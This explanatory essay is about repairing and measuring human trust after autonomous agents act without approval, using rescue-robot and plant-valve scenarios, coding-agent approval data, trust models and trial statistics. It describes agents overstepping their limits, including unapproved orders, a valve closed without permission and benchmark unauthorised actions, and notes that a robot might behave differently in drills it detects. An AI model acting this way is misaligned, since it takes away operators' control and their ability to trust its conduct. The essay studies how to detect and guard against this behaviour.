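In *Understanding Human-Agent Teaming* (Robbins-Roth, Carmody and colleagues, 2025), participants spent an hour on a simulated search-and-rescue mission with four autonomous agents, one of which violated their trust twice. The study compared five conditions, in which nobody, individual agents or the full team tried to repair trust. Participants rated their trust throughout and wrote about the experience at the end.

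People's written responses had five themes: emotional reactions, changes in performance, blame, loss of trust, and whether they had expected the violation. The themes correlated strongly with each other. Together with individual differences, they explained a significant part of the variation in how much trust people lost.

These analyses were exploratory, and participants wrote their reflections after both violations and any repair. Someone who ended the mission distrustful may have remembered more anger and blame, which would produce the same correlations. The themes describe how people react when one agent in a group violates their trust, but they don't establish who should apologise.

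If four robots jointly apologise because one closed a valve without approval, the operator has reason to doubt the three that did nothing and can't tell from the apology which one acted. It is better for each agent to account only for its own part. In Kroon's game, HelperBot did have a part to account for, because it obeyed an order without checking that the operator had approved it.

### Whether a subordinate agent should refuse

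When RescueBot orders HelperBot to lift a rock without the operator's approval, HelperBot can obey, refuse or ask the operator. If it always obeys, the limit on RescueBot has very little effect. If it refuses and tells nobody, HelperBot stays where the operator wants it, but the operator never learns that RescueBot tried to exceed its limit.

HelperBot should normally stay put and query the order, because the operator may want the rock moved. It should refuse outright if the operator has already said no or has suspended RescueBot's right to give orders. Under the exception agreed before the mission, an idle HelperBot still goes to a critically injured victim if the operator can't be reached.

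Queries take up the operator's attention, and RescueBot could use them to get HelperBot to ask on its behalf. After a second invalid order, HelperBot could therefore refuse all further orders from RescueBot and report the refusal once.

A refusal needs a reason. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues ran an online experiment with scenarios in which an AI explained its conduct to its team. Explanations increased trust when the AI had disobeyed orders but reduced it when the AI had lied. HelperBot would be disobeying another agent and not a person, so the result applies only loosely. But the Bristol robots gave no reason for being unavailable, and some people thought them rude. HelperBot could send this:

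> RescueBot has ordered me to building 6 to lift a rock. I don't have your approval, so I am staying here. Should I go?

HelperBot also needs a way to check approvals, because RescueBot might mistakenly report that it has one. When the operator approves a request, the operator's console could issue a number that covers one task, names the agents involved and expires after a few minutes. RescueBot would include the number in its order, and HelperBot would check it with the console, since checking only with RescueBot would not catch RescueBot's mistake.

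### Which agent should report the violation

RescueBot has the most information about its own order, but the fault that made it skip the request for approval may also make it skip the report. HelperBot received the order and can report it independently, unless it has the same fault. The software that carries their messages is the safest choice to report the violation, because it can compare every order with the list of approvals without relying on either robot.

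The operator should get a single report. The message software can send the facts, and RescueBot can add what its log shows about the cause. HelperBot needs to add something only if it acted on the order. If the team has no such software, HelperBot should report every order that arrives without approval, even if RescueBot has already reported it.

### A record of who ordered what

Many logs record only which machine carried out an action. For a team of agents, the record also has to include the order behind it. An invented example for the rock might look like this:

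| Time | From | To | Message or action | Approval number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04:10 | RescueBot | HelperBot | Order to come to building 6 and lift a rock | None |
| 10:04:11 | HelperBot | Operator | Query about the order | None |
| 10:04:12 | HelperBot | RescueBot | Notice that it is waiting for the operator | None |
| 10:04:40 | Operator | HelperBot | Approval to lift one rock at building 6 | 31 |
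| 10:06:05 | HelperBot | | Lifts the rock | 31 |

HelperBot acted with approval, but RescueBot did not. Under the team's limits, RescueBot had to ask before it called HelperBot, so its order at 10:04:10 would have been a violation even if HelperBot had never moved. If the log contained only the last line, an investigator would find an approved action and conclude nothing had gone wrong.

The message software should write these entries as the messages pass through it. If the agents wrote them afterwards, a language model might word an order more politely than it originally had. The record should also keep the exact wording, since "HelperBot, come here" is an order and "Could you come if the operator agrees?" is a request.

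An organisation that runs all the agents can require this. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* distinguishes that situation from one in which several organisations put agents into a shared environment and nobody controls the whole system. The organisations then need common infrastructure and agreed standards. If a contractor's robot joins the search, the rescue service and the contractor have to agree beforehand on how the robot will prove that the operator approved an order. Until they do, HelperBot should treat every order from that robot as unapproved.

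## Judging whether trust has returned and is deserved

Weeks after the plant robot closed valve 12, the engineers have changed its software and the operator has stopped complaining about it. The manager must now decide whether to restore the robot's access to the valves. That depends on whether the operator trusts the robot again and whether the robot has become less likely to act without approval.

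Whether trust has returned and whether it is deserved need separate evidence, because either can change without the other. If a well-worded apology raises the operator's trust rating for the robot from 50 to 70 out of 100 while the fault is still in the software, the robot is as likely as before to close the next valve without asking. If the engineers instead repair the fault and tell nobody, the robot becomes safer but the rating stays at 50.

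Most researchers have studied the operator's side. Studies of machine apologies most often evaluate whether trust recovers, according to the review *AI Apology* (2024). In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people choose between sending a robot out alone and steering it themselves while they also had a second task to do. Long explanations repaired trust best after a failure, and denials were best at preventing its loss, although a denial doesn't improve the next delivery. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) describes a more encouraging result, that people were more willing to trust a robot again when it apologized and visibly improved. An operator can see whether a robot delivers parcels better, but has to wait for another leak to find out whether it would ask for approval before acting on a valve.

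### What trust questionnaires measure

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed sixteen kinds of questionnaire and nine kinds of behaviour that researchers use to measure trust in machines. One of the questionnaires is Schaefer's scale, the percentage questionnaire that Kroon used in the rescue experiment. The most widely used published questionnaire is the *Checklist for Trust between People and Automation*, by Jian and colleagues (2000). Its twelve items include whether the system is deceptive, whether using it is likely to cause harm, and whether it is reliable and has integrity. Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so researchers can reverse the distrust items and report one score, or report trust and distrust separately.

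The checklist suits an unapproved action somewhat better than Schaefer's scale because it includes questions about integrity and deception. But if the answers are combined into a single score, a higher rating for reliability can still cancel out a lower one for integrity. Kohn and colleagues also describe a survey based on Mayer's model that scores ability, benevolence and integrity separately. Another survey, the *Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust*, lets people skip any question that makes no sense for a machine.

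The most common measure of trust is custom-made, often a single question about how much the person trusts the system. Kohn and colleagues warn against unvalidated scales, but a team that wants to know whether people trust the robot to ask before acting will probably have to add its own question, such as "Out of the next 100 times the robot finds a leak, how many times will it close a valve without asking?" The team can compare the answer directly with the results of a test of the robot, since both are in the same units.

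### What operators' behaviour can show

Behaviour is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, and the team can record it without interrupting anyone. Kohn and colleagues classify most of it as risk-taking, which trust can produce but which also has other causes. At the plant, the operator's behaviour could have these explanations:

| What the operator does | What it may show | What else could explain it |
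|---|---|---|
| Sends the robot to a leak alone | Trust in the robot | Nobody else is free |
| Checks the valves after every round | Doubt that the robot keeps to its limits | The shift procedure requires it |
| Vetoes a closure the robot proposes | Doubt about the robot's judgement | The operator has readings the robot lacks |
| Interrupts the robot | Doubt about what it is doing | The plan has changed |
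| Approves a request within two seconds | Confidence in the request | The operator didn't read it |

People's trust ratings often don't match their behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some studies that found a close match and others that found large differences. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, the strength of the link can vary widely, and workload and risk also affect whether people use a machine. Lee and Moray proposed that people rely on a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves, so a new operator may let a robot they distrust control the valves because they trust themselves even less. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that two people can both decide to rely on a machine when only one of them thinks it is trustworthy.

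People answering questionnaires may misremember how they felt or not act on what they report. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* therefore recommends pairing questionnaires with measures of behavior. If the operator rates their trust in the robot at 80 but checks every valve it passes, someone should ask why.

### Approvals and interruptions in a coding agent

The largest published record of such behaviour is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

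Interruptions rose as well. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That makes sense, because someone who reviews every action beforehand can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt.

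The figures don't establish that these users trusted the agent more. Some may have finally changed a setting they disliked. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. In another 14 per cent, they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, which does not indicate distrust. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort the reasons. The five most common did not include an agent exceeding its authority.

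Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic took this, too, as a sign that people were granting the agent more autonomy. If interruptions can either rise or fall as people give an agent more freedom, counting them is not enough to measure trust.

Automatic approval has since become even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that, from 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans start in "auto mode", in which a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. A session without manual approvals may now mean only that the user kept the default setting. Anyone who compared July with September would see a jump in apparent trust caused by the company's change to the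 default.

Manual approvals are not much better evidence. Users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests to act, though they rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was replaced by an obviously dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, as one would expect from approval fatigue. The checking program blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

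These are the company's own figures, published to justify a change to its product, and the testers were not risking their own code. Still, the command was plainly dangerous, so most of them must have approved it without noticing what it would do.

An independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), supports this. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An operator might similarly read every gauge report from the robot but approve its valve requests without looking closely, so checking has to be measured on the kind of action that violated trust.

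A manager can't assume that an operator has become more watchful just because they know about a violation. Among surveyed developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70 per cent said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey can't show that hearing of incidents makes anyone careless.

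### When to measure and whom to compare

A team needs to measure trust before a violation happens, because people can't reliably remember how much they used to trust an agent. It should measure again after the operator notices the violation but before anyone apologises, then after the repair, after the agent's next opportunity to overstep, and a few weeks later.

The later measurements matter because repaired trust can fade. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment that measured trust at the start, after a success, after a scripted failure, after an apology and after a short period of reflection. Participants aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust they had regained, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it. A questionnaire given only straight after the apology would have missed this, and a short reflection period shows little about whether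 trust would last through a month of shifts.

Repeated measurement cannot separate the effect of a repair from the passing of time. For that, researchers need to assign people at random to three groups, including the two that Kroon's experiment lacked. The trust scores here are invented:

| Group | Before the violation | After the violation | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, then an apology | 70 | 50 | 62 |
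| Violation, no apology | 70 | 50 | 58 |
| No violation | 70 | 71 | 75 |

People who heard the apology regained 12 points and those who heard nothing regained 8, so the apology added only 4. Trust grew to 75 in the group without a violation, so the apology group ended 13 points, not 8, below where it would otherwise have been.

With this design, the researchers still couldn't tell whether the apology made trust more accurate unless they again repaired the agent for only half of each group. If the apology raised trust by 4 points in both repaired and unrepaired agents, it made people more trusting without helping them tell which agents deserved trust.

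A plant with one operator has no comparison groups, but it can compare the operator's current checks with those from before the violation. Another person's habits are a poor baseline. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work accounted for only 2.1 per cent. The plant can also count how often the operator checks a robot that was not involved in the violation. If checks on both robots have dropped by half, the operator is probably just busier.

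### A model of trust as a running score

Trust after a violation depends partly on how much good conduct came before it and how much follows. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, put this into a simple formula:

trust = α / (α + β)

Here α is the accumulated weight of good experiences with the agent, and β is that of bad ones. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Both start above zero because people begin with some opinion of the agent. The model treats trust as a beta distribution, a spread of likely values between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its average.

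Suppose an operator has reached α = 18 and β = 2, so trust is 18/20, or 0.90. The robot then closes a valve without approval, and the operator gives the violation a weight of 5. β rises to 7 and trust falls to 18/25, or 0.72. If each good action has a weight of 1, it takes 45 of them to restore trust to 0.90 (63/70). If the operator had given the violation a weight of only 1, trust would have fallen to 18/21, about 0.86, and 9 good actions would have restored it. These weights are invented for the example.

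In general, with T for the level of trust to be restored:

good actions needed = (weight of the violation / weight of a good action) × T / (1 − T)

The last factor is 9 at a trust of 0.90 but only 1 at 0.50, so a highly trusted agent needs far more good actions to regain its earlier level of trust. The length of its record does not change how many it needs. With ten times the history (α = 180 and β = 20), the violation of weight 5 lowers trust only to 0.88, but the robot still needs 45 good actions to get back to 0.90.

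If the violations continue, trust may never recover fully. With weights of 5 for a violation and 1 for compliance, an operator's trust will eventually settle at about 0.79 if the robot oversteps on one opportunity in 20. For trust to settle at 0.90 or higher, the robot would have to overstep on no more than one opportunity in 46.

Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones and checked the drones' pictures for threats. The drones' threat alerts were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model used the drones' record, data from the other 38 people, and that person's reports from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models they had adapted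 to the same data. Most people gave failures more weight than successes.

This is a good fit on average, but the error is larger than the drop from 0.90 to 0.86 in the example, so the model could easily miss a mild violation. It also fitted some people badly. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", because their trust swung up and down. They call another group "disbelievers", because their trust stayed low whatever the drones did, so further good actions are unlikely to win them over.

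The drones' failures were also detection mistakes, which the model simply counts as failures. A robot that closes a valve without approval to stop a leak has succeeded at the task but broken a limit, and someone has to decide which of these the model should count. The model also does not represent apologies or explanations. Guo and Yang assumed that the agent's ability stays constant, whereas a repair is supposed to change the agent.

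### What a simulation adds

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated both the robots and the people. The simulated people trust a robot more when they see it succeed and less when they see it fail. Kalluri compared the results with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments with real people. For four of eight factors, such as the robot's reliability, the strength of the link with trust fell within the range found in people. The simulation also ranked the factors in much the same order as the meta-analysis.

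The simulation was less accurate about how trust is lost. In the meta-analysis, bad experiences affected trust about 1.5 times as much as good ones, and Kalluri built this ratio into each event. But over whole runs, the simulated humans lost only 0.31 points of trust for every point they gained. Kalluri concludes that many small gains can outweigh a few large losses. This is a reasonable hypothesis to test on people, and simulation is a good, inexpensive way to find such hypotheses.

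Kalluri's ranking of scenarios by final trust largely reflects the trust each one started with. The simulated teams with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust, 73 out of 100, although they completed only a third of their tasks successfully. A scenario called "Trust Recovery", with a very reliable robot, ended with the lowest, 38. But Kalluri had set the starting trust at 70 for the unreliable robot and 20 for the reliable one, so trust rose by 3 points with the unreliable robot and by 18 with the reliable one.

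It is still odd that trust rose at all in a robot that was 40 per cent reliable. In Guo and Yang's model, trust in such a robot would eventually settle at 0.40 if successes and failures had equal weight, and lower if failures weighed more. Only data from people can resolve the disagreement. So far, Guo and Yang have compared their model with individual people's trust over time, but Kalluri has not.

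The simulation also doesn't include an unapproved action. Its robots have fixed abilities and no authority limits, and the "Trust Recovery" teams start with low trust without having experienced a violation. Kalluri's results can help a researcher choose what to test, but the plant's manager can't use them to predict how the operator will react.

### How many clean trials are enough

In the worked example, the operator's trust returned to 0.90 after 45 good actions, or after only 9 if the violation had seemed minor. Neither run of good actions is long enough to show that the robot has improved.

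If an agent oversteps with probability p at each opportunity, its chance of getting through n opportunities without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. A team that wants to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p needs enough clean trials to make that chance 5 per cent or less. The table shows how many trials that takes, and how long the plant would wait if it had two suitable leaks a week.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at two leaks a week |
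|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 15 weeks |
| 5% or more | 59 | 30 weeks |
| 1% or more | 299 | Almost 3 years |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | About 29 years |

Shorter tests are much less informative than people tend to think. In AuthorizationBench, agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 per cent of runs. An agent with that violation rate has about a 12 per cent chance (0.808¹⁰) of completing ten trials without a violation. The operator in the example trusts the robot as much as ever after 45 clean trials, but a robot that oversteps on one opportunity in 20 has a 10 per cent chance of completing that many without a violation.

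The calculation depends on three assumptions, and each can fail:

- The trials are independent. If the engineers stage the same leak at valve 12 fifty-nine times, they learn a lot about that leak and little about the rest of the plant. The trials have to vary in the ways that real leaks do, including the conditions of the original violation.
- The agent doesn't change. A new language model or rules file can bring the fault back, so the count should start again after any update that could affect how the agent asks for approval. A company that updates its agent every month may never reach 59.
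- Each trial is a real opportunity to overstep. The robot must have a reason to close a valve, be able to send the command, and need approval that it doesn't yet have.

The plant can gather evidence about the robot faster by staging leaks. An engineer feeds the robot a false vapour reading, and the control system intercepts any command before it reaches the valve. These drills are useful evidence only if the robot behaves as it would in a real leak, which is doubtful if it can detect the interception.

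After a violation during the trials, the team is right to restart the count from zero only if the engineers have changed the agent. If the team keeps restarting until it gets 59 clean trials in a row, any agent that sometimes asks for approval will eventually pass. With one violation, the team needs 93 trials in total to rule out a violation rate of 5 per cent.

Finding the cause can save much of this effort. If the robot closes the valve without asking every time it uses the old rules file, and asks every time it uses the corrected one, a few varied tests are far more convincing than the same number of clean trials would be if the cause were unknown. Even then, the engineers have shown only that they repaired this fault, and the robot may have others.

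How low the rate needs to be depends on the harm an unapproved closure could do. With about 100 leaks a year, a rate just under 5 per cent could mean almost five such closures. That may be tolerable for a valve on a cooling-water line, but not for one that can raise the pressure across the plant.

### Deciding what to do

Evidence that the agent is trustworthy is strong if the engineers have found and repaired the cause, or if the agent has passed enough clean trials for the harm involved. The team can measure trust on the same scale with the question about the next 100 leaks. An operator who expects no violations after ten clean trials is more confident than the evidence allows, while one who still expects twenty after 299 clean trials trusts the robot too little.

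| | Strong evidence of trustworthiness | Weak evidence of trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Return authority a step at a time, and keep logging what the agent does | Keep the enforced limits, tell the operator what nobody has tested yet, and stop any messages meant to reassure |
| Low trust | Show the operator the repair and the results, and let them set some trials of their own | Keep the agent away from the decision it took, use it for other work, and find the cause or replace it |

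An operator who distrusts the robot despite strong evidence may have noticed something the trials didn't cover, so the manager should ask what it is before trying to persuade them. If the operator can name a situation that worries them, such as two alarms at once, the engineers can test it.

High trust with weak evidence is the most dangerous combination, because nobody has a reason to complain. The operator wants the robot back on the valves, the technician is tired of walking to them, and the robot apologized well. The manager should still keep the robot off the valves until the engineers have found the cause or the trials are complete.
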